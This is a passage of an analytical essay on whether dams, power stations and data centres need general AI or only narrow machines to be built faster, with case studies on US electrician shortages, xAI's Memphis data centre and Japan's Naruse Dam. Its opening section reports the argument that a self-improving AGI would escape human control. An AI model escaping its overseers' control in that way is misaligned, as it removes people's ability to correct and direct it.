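# Whether large engineering projects need general AI to go faster, or only better machines for single tasks

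## What limits a large project, and what kinds of automation could help

Large engineering projects, such as dams, power stations, data centres and space stations, take years and draw on many trades. Machines have long done part of the work, and one driver with a modern excavator moves more earth than a large gang with shovels. A side question in the debate over artificial general intelligence is now whether better machines could make such projects several times faster, and how capable those machines would have to be. Here, general AI, or AGI, means AI that can do most of the work people do, including tasks nobody prepared it for, at a competitive cost.

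Some writers hold that the supply of workers determines how fast large projects are built, and that only general AI could lift that limit. Others expect machines for single tasks to be enough. Permits, equipment and organisation may hold projects back more than labour does, in which case neither would help much.

### The case for doing without general AI

Most people who call general AI unnecessary do so because they think it dangerous. Von Wendt (2023), in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, argued that a self-improving AGI would escape human control, that nobody knows how to give it a beneficial goal, and that developers should therefore build powerful specialised systems instead. He saw large untapped potential for these in transport, industry, energy and medicine, and thought they could even carry people into space. His examples included self-driving cars, automated production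 and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He conceded that a network of narrow systems could not match one self-improving AGI, and that developing all of them might be harder and more costly than developing one general system, which would then improve itself. He claimed that the narrow route leads to a good enough future at far lower risk, but not that it is as fast or as cheap.

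*Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists hopeful developments that do not depend on AGI, including abundant solar and nuclear energy, space travel and "automation of all kinds", which meant combining software, robotics, logistics and mechanical engineering with the AI that already existed. The author expected this automation to spread gradually through factories, cleaning and maintenance. The author also thought that energy faced fewer and fewer technical barriers, though regulatory ones might remain.

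Commenters were not persuaded. One argued that AI that could run many kinds of robot, and so do nearly all manufacturing and maintenance, would make energy and space travel trivial. The commenter pictured an empty field turning into a new Hong Kong within a year. Buildings would arrive as modules that fold up to fit on a truck, and when the plumbing failed, a robot would pull the whole bathroom off the side of the building and fit another. Much of the speed in that picture comes from the redesigned building, though. Installing modules that always have the same shape and go in the same way is the kind of task that suits a single-purpose machine.

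Another commenter argued that the world's population will decline over this century, that a smaller workforce will have to look after more old people, and that AGI matters because it would let progress continue regardless of the number of humans. This argument treats a shortage of new ideas and a shortage of workers as one problem, though a country can have one without the other. On climate change, the original poster replied that nuclear power has been a mature technology for decades, which implies that institutions are to blame. Someone else thought SpaceX would be much further ahead if it did not have to wait for approvals from aviation and wildlife agencies; an opponent replied that space tourism lacks customers for whom a flight is worth the cost. The participants relied more on plausibility than on schedules or counts of hours. They also disagreed less than the titles suggest, since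 the original poster agreed that a good future would eventually need AGI and disputed only the urgency.

The physicist Aguirre (2025) made the case at greater length in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to block AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control. This includes controllable general-purpose models that match an ordinary person across many tasks, so he is not arguing only for narrow machines. He argues that better nuclear physics does not require an artificial nuclear physicist, because human physicists would gladly use better tools. He admits that some gains, above all in medicine, would come later. But his examples come mostly from research, where insight is scarce. Better tools don't add electricians to a building site, and how much more the existing ones get done depends on which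 of their tasks the tools take over.

The engineer Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejected the choice between general AI and specialised machines. He argued that a collection of specialised AI services can have general intelligence without any one of them having it. He called the collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and wrote that its "C" amounts to the "G" in AGI. He compared the set of all possible tasks to a floor and each service to a tile. A new task goes to the tile that fits it best. If no tile covers the task, a deeper layer of services that train other services makes a new one, and the first user bears the burden of the data and computing required. Below that, a still broader layer does AI research and needs even more resources. Drexler recognised the objection that so many separate systems might be expensive to develop, and he relied on the automation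 of AI development to bring the cost down.

Four years later, Drexler revised part of this view. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), he wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, whereas large language models (LLMs) had shown that a single general technology can translate, write code and answer medical questions. Developers train broadly first and then adapt the result to a task, which he summed up as "Generality facilitates specialization". His position in the dispute is odd, because a complete collection of his services, extended to physical work, would count as general AI by the definition above, whatever its parts look like. In his picture, what matters to someone building a dam is the cost of adding the next service.

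### A scale from single-task machines to general AI

Narrow automation is a machine or program that does one task or a small family of tasks and needs new engineering before it can do another. A robot that lays solar panels cannot lay bricks until someone redesigns it. A general-purpose model is an existing AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of task without separate engineering for each, but cannot do all human work. These types are points on a scale, with general AI at the far end. Aguirre also describes the types in his own, longer list as points on a scale.

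The set-up cost changes along the scale. This is what somebody must spend on engineering, programming and site preparation before a machine can do a task. Near the narrow end, every new task brings a large new set-up cost, while at the far end the cost should be close to that of briefing a new colleague. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose a similar measure, although they think AGI is a muddled goal. They favour specialised systems because they think a system that spreads finite resources over many tasks will do worse at each. They want to measure how quickly an AI learns a new task, and a machine that learns new tasks quickly has low set-up costs.

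Physical work fits poorly on all such scales. Aguirre's "full" AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks, and he tells readers to imagine it in any job that people do mainly by computer or phone. An AI could meet that standard and still be unable to pull a cable through a conduit. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise object that a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, covers only cognitive tasks. For construction, the definition has to include manual work, and therefore the machines that would do it.

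For work on a computer, the strongest models of late 2026 are far along the scale. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have settled famous open problems in mathematics. In March 2025, Aguirre's only possible example of an expert-level system was OpenAI's o3, and only for mathematics, programming and some of the sciences. The 2026 models are still general-purpose models, not general AI in the sense used here. A model can lift or weld things only through a robot or a vehicle, which has its own costs and limits.

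In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance. This is safer for the operator, but it saves labour only if one operator can look after several machines. Learned control uses a model trained on data to steer the machine, instead of rules that programmers write for each motion. Such a machine may still do only one job. But if engineers can teach it the next job with new data and no new mechanism, its set-up cost falls, and it moves some way along the scale, though it is still far from general AI.

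### What sets the pace of a project

Planners divide a project into activities and record which must wait for which. The chain of dependent activities that takes longest is the critical path. It sets the earliest possible finish date, so speeding up any other activity does not bring that date forward. Planners also count the hours of work, divided into direct labour (hands-on building) and indirect labour (supervision, engineering, inspection and administration). A good deal of confusion about automation comes from assuming that a saving in labour hours is also a saving in calendar time, or the reverse. Three invented examples show how much the two savings can differ.

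Suppose first that labour is the only limit, and that a fixed workforce builds one power station a year. Machines take over a share *s* of the hours, and the freed workers can do any of the remaining work. Each station then needs 1 − *s* of the former human hours, so the same workforce builds 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises by the same factor. Automating 50% of the hours doubles the pace, while automating 80% multiplies it by five, 90% by ten and 95% by twenty.

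The shape of that curve explains much of the appeal of general AI. Going from 90% to 95% removes only one in twenty of the original hours, but it doubles the pace, just as removing the first half did. If narrow machines stall at 80%, they would still make projects five times as fast, but making them twenty times as fast would require something else that could do the remaining tasks.

The formula overstates the gain from automation because machines need people to supervise and repair them. If every ten hours of replaced work require one new hour of supervision and repair, then 95% automation leaves 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 human hours out of every hundred, and the speedup factor drops from 20 to about 7. Indirect labour also limits the gain. Where it makes up 30 of every 100 hours, robots that did all the direct work would make the project at most 3.3 times as fast. Some of that indirect work is drawings,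 schedules and paperwork, which existing general-purpose models may be able to automate before robots can do the wiring.

Suppose a project lasts 40 months, including 10 months of earthworks on the critical path, and new machines do the earthworks three times as fast. The earthworks then take 3.3 months and the project takes 33.3, which makes it 1.2 times as fast. Even if the earthworks took no time at all, the project would still take 30 months. The gain can be smaller if the critical path shifts. If a transformer ordered on the first day needs 36 months to arrive and go into service, the project takes 36 months, and the faster earthworks save four months instead of 6.7. General AI operating the same excavators would be limited in the same way. It could save more time only by shortening other activities, and some of those, such as waiting for a permit or a factory production slot, involve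 very little labour on the site.

The last example again measures work in hours, but now workers cannot switch jobs. A firm has 1,000 fully busy workers, 100 of them electricians, and machines take over all the work of the other 900. The firm gets no faster, although the formula gives a tenfold speedup when 90% of the work is automated. Each building still needs as many electricians' hours as before, and the electricians had none to spare. Electrical work has become a weak link, which is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output.

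General AI is only one way around a weak link. If 100 of the freed workers retrain as electricians, output doubles, and if all 900 do, it rises tenfold, though only after the years that training takes. A machine that halved the hours the electricians need would also double output. In this firm, that one narrow machine would speed up work more than all the machines that replaced the other 900 people, although it would save only 5% of the original hours.

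The manager of a single project can also pay more. In a region with 10,000 electricians, a data centre that needs 500 can soon hire them by offering well above the going wage, which leaves 500 vacancies elsewhere. If every project tries this at once and together they need 12,000, wages rise and 2,000 posts stay empty. Higher pay does add labour through overtime, migration and apprenticeships, but not quickly. One rich project may therefore never face a shortage that limits a country's building programme as a whole. Surveys in which employers report that they cannot find workers do not show whether the shortage affects only some projects or limits construction as a whole. Estimates of how fast an industry that builds its own machines could grow, such as Binder's and those of the research group Forethought, apply to the whole economy and not to one site.

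### When a machine is worth building

Even if a machine could do a task, it might not be built. A machine pays for itself when the saving per unit, multiplied by the number of units, exceeds the set-up cost. The saving per unit is the cost of doing the job by hand minus the cost of running the machine. The table applies this rule to four hypothetical tasks on a large solar plant, first with a set-up cost of $2 million per task and then with $50,000.

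| Task | Saving per unit | Quantity | Total saving | Pays at $2 million? | Pays at $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laying a panel | $5 | 1,000,000 | $5,000,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing a length of cable tray | $20 | 20,000 | $400,000 | No | Yes |
| Rerouting a pipe round an obstacle | $500 | 200 | $100,000 | No | Yes |
| Repairing a damaged gate | $5,000 | 1 | $5,000 | No | No |

The pipe machine saves a hundred times as much per unit as the panel machine, but at $2 million it still loses money. This is why automation goes first to work that repeats. But if the plant involves 300 different tasks like the pipe, automating them all would save $30 million, six times as much as automating the panels. Separate machines for them would cost $600 million, so nobody would build them. If set-up cost $50,000 per task instead, the total would be $15 million, and automating the whole group would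 be worthwhile. The gate needs a set-up cost below $5,000, which is about what it costs to explain the job to a competent person. If general AI matters to construction at all, it would be by making it worthwhile to automate the many small jobs for which no one would ever design a robot, even if it lays panels no better than a panel robot does.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), a forum reply to Drexler, makes the same argument with larger invented numbers. If automating each task in the economy costs $1 trillion, companies will automate tasks slowly, starting with the most profitable. If instead a general system costs $999 billion once, and each task after that costs $1 billion, the first task is no cheaper than before, but a hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. The reply concludes that automation would then arrive in one large jump, but adds that generality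 itself increases by degrees, which would make the jump less abrupt.

The example suits software better than building. Translation and coding can share one model, and adapting it takes little more than data and computing. A pipe-fitting robot and a crane can also share a model, but each needs its own hardware and safety certificate, and somebody has to bring each of them to the site. If $1.5 million of the $2 million in the table goes on hardware and site preparation, even a perfect, free general AI would leave three quarters of the set-up cost in place. Advocates of general AI answer that one type of mass-produced robot could do many trades with ordinary tools, which would spread the hardware cost as well. That is a claim about robotics and manufacturing, so progress in language models does not establish it.

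The quantity in the rule can be added up across several sites. Drexler pointed out that when many machines share the same development work, several of the costs per machine fall as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of machines. If fifty solar plants follow one design and have the same awkward pipe, the total saving is $5 million, so the narrow machine is worth buying at its full price of $2 million. Standard designs can therefore provide some of the benefits that people expect from general AI.

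*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how scale affects automation, using 420 tasks in 263 American occupations that computer vision could at least partly take over. A firm that had to pay for its own system would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for only about 11% of the pay for those tasks. The share rises sharply if one supplier serves the whole economy. Consistent with the break-even rule, the model predicts no automation where the fixed cost of development alone exceeds the possible saving in labour. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which discusses an earlier version of this research, describes a disruptive first phase in which firms automate whatever is already profitable, and a slower second phase in which the remaining tasks are automated only once AI becomes much cheaper or new ways of doing business emerge.

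Li and colleagues found that most of the firm-level saving came from partial automation, in which people finish what the system cannot do reliably. This is because good accuracy is fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy is very expensive. Taken with the first example, this suggests that a twentyfold gain will be hard to reach. Automating the last few per cent of the hours adds the most speed, but it is likely to cost the most and saves little in wages. A firm that minimises its costs may well stop after automating 80% of the hours and build five times as fast. A severe shortage of workers would raise wages and lead the firm to automate more. The study covers image-recognition tasks, where accuracy is the obstacle. Machines on a building site must also do the physical work, so the 11% figure is not a forecast for construction.

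The need for reliability also makes it harder to separate narrow systems from general ones. Aguirre notes that if each step of a twenty-step job succeeds 97% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about half the time, and that people do such jobs constantly. He also concedes that driving, nominally one narrow task, requires extensive knowledge of the real world to be safe enough. Drexler made a similar point earlier about translation, which improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and much else, even though the system only translates. If building work is like driving, a machine for a single trade may need a broadly trained model inside it, and its makers will have to pay for that training or use an existing model.

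## Data centres in the United States and the shortage of electricians

Data centres, the buildings that house and cool the computers behind AI and other online services, are the obvious place to look for a real shortage of electricians. Their owners have money and are in a hurry, and much of the site work requires licensed electricians. KPMG (2026) reports that spending on data-centre construction in July 2026 was 57% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth of any category. However, even a severe shortage might delay these projects only slightly if the finished buildings would have had to wait for electricity anyway.

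### The evidence that workers are short

Contractors blame labour shortages for delays more than anything else. The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) draws on a July and August questionnaire that 1,830 people at construction firms answered at least in part. Of the respondents, 42% said shortages of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. Long waits for electrical equipment came next at 29%, followed by orders from the owner to halt or redesign (28%), government delays such as missing approvals or inspectors (26%) and waits for other materials and equipment (26%). Only 26% reported no significant delay.

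The year before, 45% had blamed worker shortages, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Workforce Shortages Are Leading Cause Of Project Delays*, which drew on nearly 1,400 firms. The fall is weak evidence that the shortage is easing, because two random samples of those sizes could differ by three points by chance, and here the firms chose whether to reply.

The question measures how many firms had delays, so a contractor who waited a fortnight for plasterers counts the same as one who lost half a year. The delayed work may not have been on the critical path either. Only 28% of respondents had worked on a data centre in the previous twelve months. Among those, the most common complaint was the availability of workers or subcontractors, but contractors usually arrive after the owner has spent years securing power and permits, so they see little of those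 waits. The association can also use the results to argue for more public money for training and a new visa programme for construction workers.

Some of the other answers are harder to explain as lobbying. Of the firms, 55% had raised manual workers' base pay by more than they did a year earlier. But 37% had cut their headcount by at least 5%, slightly more than had increased it by that much, so the country was not simply short of builders. Of the firms trying to hire electricians, 81% found it difficult, the highest share for any craft. The shares for mechanics (79%) and concrete workers (76%) were close behind, however, which suggests that contractors complain about hiring for almost every craft.

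Prices are better evidence because they reflect what people actually pay. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) found that building costs in Pittsburgh, Baltimore, Dallas and similar markets had risen by more than 7% in a year, compared with 3.9% nationally. It also cited reports that specialised workers can double their wages by moving to data centres. Wages explain only part of the gap, because building costs include materials and local suppliers were also struggling to meet demand.

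*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates the shortage of skilled tradespeople. It converts investment forecasts into megawatts of capacity and assumes a fixed amount of labour per megawatt: 5 person-years for data centres, 6 for new generation and 0.05 for transmission. It estimates that if AI transforms the economy as electrification did, the country will need about 140,000 more skilled tradespeople by 2030 than it would otherwise have. If the boom ends like the dot-com bubble, it will need 63,000 more.

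A rough check gives a number of the same order as the 140,000. The high scenario involves about 50 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity, and building that much data centre capacity with as much generation would take some 550,000 person-years, or 110,000 people working for five years. But the 140,000 includes pipefitters, welders, machine operators and labourers as well as electricians, and it depends on the most ambitious of three scenarios. Smith's summary from the same think tank, *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, gives the figure without saying that it depends on that scenario. The model also uses a fixed amount of labour per megawatt, so it leaves out any reduction in labour from new building methods.

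Estimates of the electrical share of the work differ widely. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, a union, puts it at 45–70% of construction cost, and *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat* (Fore, 2026) repeats this range. However, an electrical subcontractor's bill can include expensive equipment as well as wages. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that electricians work 30–40% of the hours. CSIS estimates 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or 18% of its total. It took its mix of jobs from official statistics on general building contractors, which exclude the specialist subcontractors that employ most electricians. CSIS may therefore understate the need for electricians, even if its headline figure is somewhat high.

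Two other popular numbers do not measure the shortage of electricians for data centres. Quartz reported an official projection of a "shortage" of 81,000 electricians a year, but that is the number of job openings, including those left by people who retire or change occupation. Another trade association's estimate that the industry needs 349,000 extra workers in 2026 covers all American construction, as Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) pointed out.

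Commercial electrical apprenticeships have far more applicants than places, so the shortage does not come from a lack of interest in the job. Fore, citing the contractors' association, reported that applications rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024. Apprentices need instructors, but CSIS found that instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000, while electricians with data-centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field. Raising instructors' pay would be a cheap remedy, but an apprenticeship takes four to five years, so it would not produce qualified electricians in time for a building due next year.

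### Waits for power, equipment and permits

In February 2026, Sightline Climate (2026), a company that tracks energy projects, estimated that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide for that year would not open on time. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) linked the expected delays to limited power, scarce grid equipment and local opposition, but did not mention labour.

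Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, rejected the American version of this claim. They argued that many of the supposedly late projects had been announced without finance, equipment or a grid connection, and that nobody should have expected them in 2026. Sightline had counted about 5 GW under construction nationwide, while satellite images showed more than that at the sites of just two large technology companies. SemiAnalysis, which published the paper, sells its own forecasts and so has a strong incentive to criticise a competitor's. But Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) also found that developers apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site, so a cancelled application does not necessarily mean that a data centre will go unbuilt. Historically, about 72% of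 data centres due within the next four quarters opened on time. Goldman Sachs expected about 60% of capacity to do so over the coming year.

The waits for power are still real. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026), which summarises an article in Inc. magazine, names access to electricity as the biggest obstacle. In August 2026, proposed projects totalling roughly 600 GW had yet to secure power, while 183 GW were covered by signed agreements with utilities. The transformers that raise a generator's output to grid voltage took more than three years on average to arrive. Knuhtsen and colleagues reported multi-year waits for gas turbines and waits of seven to ten years for a grid connection in several metropolitan areas. Solar farms also have to wait for a grid connection.

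Most of these waits begin before electricians arrive on site. Bontigui and colleagues estimated that permits take 12 to 13 months, which cannot overlap with construction. A conventional 50 MW data centre then takes 18 to 24 months to build: four to six for groundworks, about three and a half for the shell, seven to eleven for mechanical and electrical fitting-out, and three to eight for commissioning, which tests that everything works together. Electricians matter most in the last two stages. The data centre can open only when the building is finished, has power and has received its chips, so finishing the building sooner does not bring the opening forward if the power or the chips are late.

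Knuhtsen and colleagues traced three real delays in detail, and a shortage of workers was not the stated cause of any of them:

- In New Mexico, a campus for Oracle planned to run on its own gas turbines. The developers could not get air permits in time and switched to fuel cells. These still needed gas from a new pipeline, which the state had already refused to let cross its land. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for first power to 2029.
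- In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised a first 50 MW phase in four months. Late suppliers added two months. The shell went up very fast, but installing and commissioning the equipment took far longer, and the phase took ten or eleven months in all, still quick by the standards of the industry.
- In Denton, Texas, the company Core Scientific ran into permit problems, a redesign to suit new chips, bad weather, and probably an exploding transformer.

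Slow installation in the New Jersey case could be due to a shortage of electricians as easily as to difficult work. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the shortage of electrical talent the biggest problem slowing the company's American data centres, according to Fore. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved some completion dates from 2027 to 2028, partly for lack of workers, but Oracle denied any delay. Goldman Sachs lists supply-chain problems and labour shortages as the most common causes of delay, while Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* ranks labour second to power.

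These accounts are consistent if they describe different stages of a project. Power is the first constraint on most of the capacity that nobody has started to build, and more electricians on site would not open it sooner. Once a project has power and permits, late equipment and a shortage of workers are more likely to cause delays. Business Report notes that projects which break ground usually get finished, because by then their developers have more secure access to labour, equipment and finance.

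Developers are also turning to on-site power to avoid waiting for a grid connection, which makes labour matter more. By September 2026 SemiAnalysis had counted firm orders for 75 GW of on-site generating equipment for AI data centres, about 20 GW of it ordered in the second quarter. By the figures CSIS uses, a megawatt of generation takes even more labour than a megawatt of data centre, so a developer who generates power on site may more than double the number of workers the project needs.

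### Memphis in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed in 2024 how much time a determined owner can save without new machines. It turned a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus, in 122 days according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. xAI had turned down quotes of 18 to 24 months for a new building, as Research & Development World reported. If both figures are right, the project went about five times as fast as a conventional one.

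The 122-day figure comes from the company itself, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. A fuller chronology in *The Factory That Changed Everything* begins in December 2023, when Phoenix LLC bought the factory. In July 2024 the local utility agreed to enlarge the factory's 8 MW supply. The regional power authority did not approve 150 MW from the grid until November, eleven months after the purchase and some time after the computers had started running.

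xAI relied on human workers to build its Memphis data centre and saved time in other ways. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) described workers in fluorescent vests digging up the surrounding land and construction trucks coming and going. xAI used an existing factory, which made most of the groundworks and the shell unnecessary. That work takes about eight and a half months for a new 50 MW building. xAI also built its own substation in 97 days for $24 million, and it rented generators and a quarter of the country's mobile cooling equipment. Training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived, according to Nvidia, whose account Lockwood cites.

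The company also saved time on permits by running gas turbines without them, on the ground that the turbines were portable. The encyclopedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)* explains that the county health department regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. Neighbours and environmental groups objected to the pollution.

The Memphis project is strong evidence that a data centre built by human crews need not take 18 months, but much weaker evidence that the whole industry could build as fast. Four such projects at once would have needed every mobile cooling unit in the United States, and the number of empty factories near a power line and a gas main is limited. Electricians are also in limited supply, though one rich company can always hire them away from other employers.

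### Slower houses in Abilene

In Abilene, Texas, homebuilders lost electricians to Stargate, a huge data centre that OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Crusoe were building outside the city. When The Texas Tribune visited local builders in April 2026, Gene Lantrip said his houses took two months longer to build than before the data centres came. His electrical subcontractor had lost two lead men and several helpers to the site, which paid double. Scotty Wristen, who runs an electrical firm, had lost five workers. He paid $20 an hour, while the data centre paid $35 plus overtime and a daily allowance. He replaced them with school leavers, whose costly mistakes meant "four or five months of hell" before they were useful.

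The two-month figure is one builder's estimate, and an expanding air force base had also added to the demand for housing. But the site's size and wages make the mechanism plausible. More than 9,000 people worked at the Abilene site at its peak, according to Bontigui and colleagues, and Crusoe had raised wages by 30% to attract them. If 30–40% of the crew were electricians, the site employed around 2,700 to 3,600 of them, equal to 4–5% of the roughly 71,000 electricians employed in Texas, although some of the crew came from other states.

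Homebuilders cannot outbid data centres for electricians, because a delay costs a data centre's owner so much more. Bontigui and colleagues put the cost of an idle month at about $500,000 per megawatt, since the expensive chips lose value even when there is no building to house them. For a 50 MW hall, that is $25 million a month. Fitting out the hall takes about 600,000 hours of labour, perhaps 210,000 of them by electricians, who cost about $63 an hour with overtime and site premiums. Doubling the electricians' pay for the whole job would add roughly $13 million, which the owner would recover by opening 16 days sooner.

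Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in SemiAnalysis in June that a developer short of labour can bring it in from across the country. Bontigui and colleagues wrote there in July that nobody can quickly fix a shortage of electricians and pipefitters. Both can be right, because a single project can bring in workers, but when every project does so, the workers only move from one site to another. By late November, electricians were in turn leaving Abilene for sites that paid at least three times as much, according to CNBC reporting that Voltgrid News relayed.

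Texas has made it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there. This helps builders in Texas but doesn't increase the number of electricians nationally. If the same electricians could get more done, everyone who needs them would benefit, including people waiting for houses, even in places where data centres are waiting for power.

### What factories and robots have taken over

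The biggest saving so far has come from moving electrical work from the building site to factories. Electricians usually assemble a data centre's electrical rooms on site, piece by piece. A prefabricated room arrives by truck with its switchgear, batteries and wiring already installed and tested under power at the factory. People do much of the assembly, so most of this is not automation. But they work indoors at fixed stations while other crews are still preparing the ground, and the factory can be in a town where electricians are available.

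Amazon's Project Houdini extends the method to server halls, building sections of a hall in a factory with racks, power distribution, cabling and lighting in place. According to the company's internal documents, as summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026), this reduces the work from about 15 weeks to two or three and saves up to 50,000 electrician-hours per data centre. Bontigui and colleagues give a saving of more than 50,000 hours per module, which is hard to believe, because PropNewsTime puts the labour for an entire hall at only 60,000 to 80,000 hours.

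Bontigui and colleagues also estimated the effect of using as much prefabrication as possible in building a 50 MW data centre. The speedup factors in the last column follow from their estimates.

| Measure | Conventional | Prefabricated | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians' hours on site | 100% | about 15% | 6.7 |
| All fitting-out hours on site, per MW | 12,000 | 4,500 | 2.7 |
| Construction time | 18–24 months | 12–18 months | about 1.6 |
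| Construction and permits | 30–35 months or more | 24–30 months | about 1.2 |

The change that lets an electrician serve nearly seven times as many megawatts shortens the time to opening by a factor of only 1.2. The lower rows matter more to the owner of one building, and the top row matters more to a country short of electricians.

These are estimates for a reference design, and the analysts had help from several companies that sell or use modules. They reduced the vendors' claims, some of which promised 50% or even 85% faster work by counting only part of a project. Operators and contractors also complained to them that modules had proved unreliable and that sending crews to the site had used up the time saved. Factories have backlogs too, and Vertiv, a large supplier, needed more than a year to deliver its modular systems. The analysts expected prefabrication of some kind to reach just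 over 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028.

Robots on the site have a smaller role. A layout robot, such as the one made by the American company Dusty Robotics, drives across a bare floor and prints the positions of walls, pipes and conduits from the digital plan. People otherwise mark these positions with tape measures and chalk lines. Hilti, a toolmaker from Liechtenstein, sells a robot that drills holes in ceilings for the rods that carry pipes and cable trays, which spares people a tiring overhead job. Both robots are narrow automation, and they suit large, open floors with thousands of similar marks or holes. But if marking and drilling took 10% of an electrician's hours, machines that took over all of it would raise output by only 11%.

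So far, general-purpose AI has been used more in the office than on site. Contractors in the 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America expected AI to affect their firms most in estimating and bidding (67%), reviewing documents and contracts (66%), scheduling (62%) and project management (49%). About half thought AI and robotics would be good for the industry over five years. These are expectations, and none of the four tasks involves installing cables. In electrical design, however, Bontigui and colleagues describe software from Aran Industries that reduces more than two months of work by several engineers to some hours of computing and a review by one engineer. That could shorten the critical path where a factory is waiting for drawings.

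### What electricians still do on the site

Suppose the rooms arrive complete, one robot has marked the floor and another has drilled the ceiling. The electricians' remaining work is roughly as follows.

1. They inspect each module for damage from the journey, help the crane crew to place it, and join up sections that were too big to travel in one piece.
2. They install conduits and cable trays between the modules, the substation and the generators. Where a pipe or beam is not quite where the drawing has it, they find another route.
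3. They pull the cables through, often as a team, without kinking them or tearing the insulation.
4. They cut and strip each cable end, fit a connector, bolt it down to the right tightness and label it. They also connect the equipment to earth.
5. Before switching anything on, they test the insulation and check that every conductor goes where it should.
6. They check the controls point by point. Every power unit, control panel and sensor must have the right wiring, address and name, and must report correctly to the system that runs the building.
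7. They switch on one system at a time, and then run everything together while they simulate failures such as the loss of the grid or of a pump.
8. When something doesn't work, they find out why and repair it, sometimes inside a module that passed its test at the factory.

A drilling robot, even a better one, does none of this. The steps also need very different kinds of help. Checking the controls is slow because a large site has hundreds of power units, each with dozens or hundreds of points to check. Bontigui and colleagues call this the real bottleneck of commissioning at scale. Some operators now do part of the checking in the factory. Software can compare thousands of names and addresses with the drawings. An existing general-purpose model could probably sort out many of the mismatches, but a person still has to move any wire that is in the wrong place.

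Pulling and connecting cables is hard to automate mainly because it takes manual skill. The work is a little different each time, and a bad joint can start a fire, so a robot would need to be dexterous and very reliable, but it would not need to be able to do most human jobs. Designers can also remove some of the work by replacing individual cables with factory-made power rails or plug-in connections, as they have already done inside the modules.

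Fault-finding comes closest to needing general ability, because the faults worth an expert's time are the ones nobody planned for. An electrician tracing a tripping breaker combines the drawings, the readings, the smell of a hot connection and a guess about what the last crew did. A model on a tablet might supply much of the reasoning while a less experienced worker inspects and handles the equipment. Someone would still have to travel to the site, but scarce experts could cover more sites, and Wristen's apprentices might become useful sooner.

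The final tests can't be run in a factory beforehand, because the utility supply, the generators and the batteries are first connected to each other on site. If the grid connection is a year late, the finished building has to wait for it, whether people or machines did the wiring.

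## Naruse Dam in Japan and its driverless machines

On data-centre sites, robots mark floors and drill ceilings while people do nearly everything else. At Naruse Dam in Akita Prefecture, northern Japan, driverless machines did most of the biggest job on the site, spreading and compacting more than four million cubic metres of fill. This is one of the clearest successes of narrow automation in civil engineering. The builders regularly published figures on staffing and progress, so it is possible to estimate how much labour the machines saved and how much time, if any.

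### A dam that suits machines

The dam is 114.5 m high and 755 m long, with a volume of about 4.85 million cubic metres. It will hold back floods, supply water to farms and homes, and generate electricity. Japan's infrastructure ministry ordered it from a joint venture of Kajima, Maeda and Takenaka Civil Engineering. *Construction Example of Japan's Largest Trapezoidal CSG Dam* (Ohi, Ogura and Matsumoto, 2025) describes it as the first trapezoidal CSG dam to exceed 100 m in height.

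Cemented sand and gravel (CSG) makes up almost nine tenths of the dam. Builders dig up stones and gravel near the site and mix them with cement and water. According to the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, CSG requires little of the size-sorting and washing that ordinary concrete needs, uses a simpler plant and allows fast building with general-purpose machines. The dam is a broad trapezoid in cross-section. A shell of ordinary concrete protects the two faces, and more concrete near the upstream foot forms an inspection gallery and blocks seepage (樋口, 2013, *台形 CSG ダム*).

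Machines lay the fill in thin layers. A truck tips out a heap, a bulldozer spreads it and a roller compacts it, then they repeat this a few metres further on. The surface is wide and mostly open to the sky, so satellite positioning works almost everywhere, and people on foot rarely need to be there. The infrastructure ministry's casebook on dam sites, *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, gives repetition and large working areas as the reasons big dams suit trials of new technology. At Naruse, the choice of material had simplified much of the work before any robots arrived, by reducing most of the dam to a few motions that three kinds of machine could repeat.

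### How the A4CSEL system works

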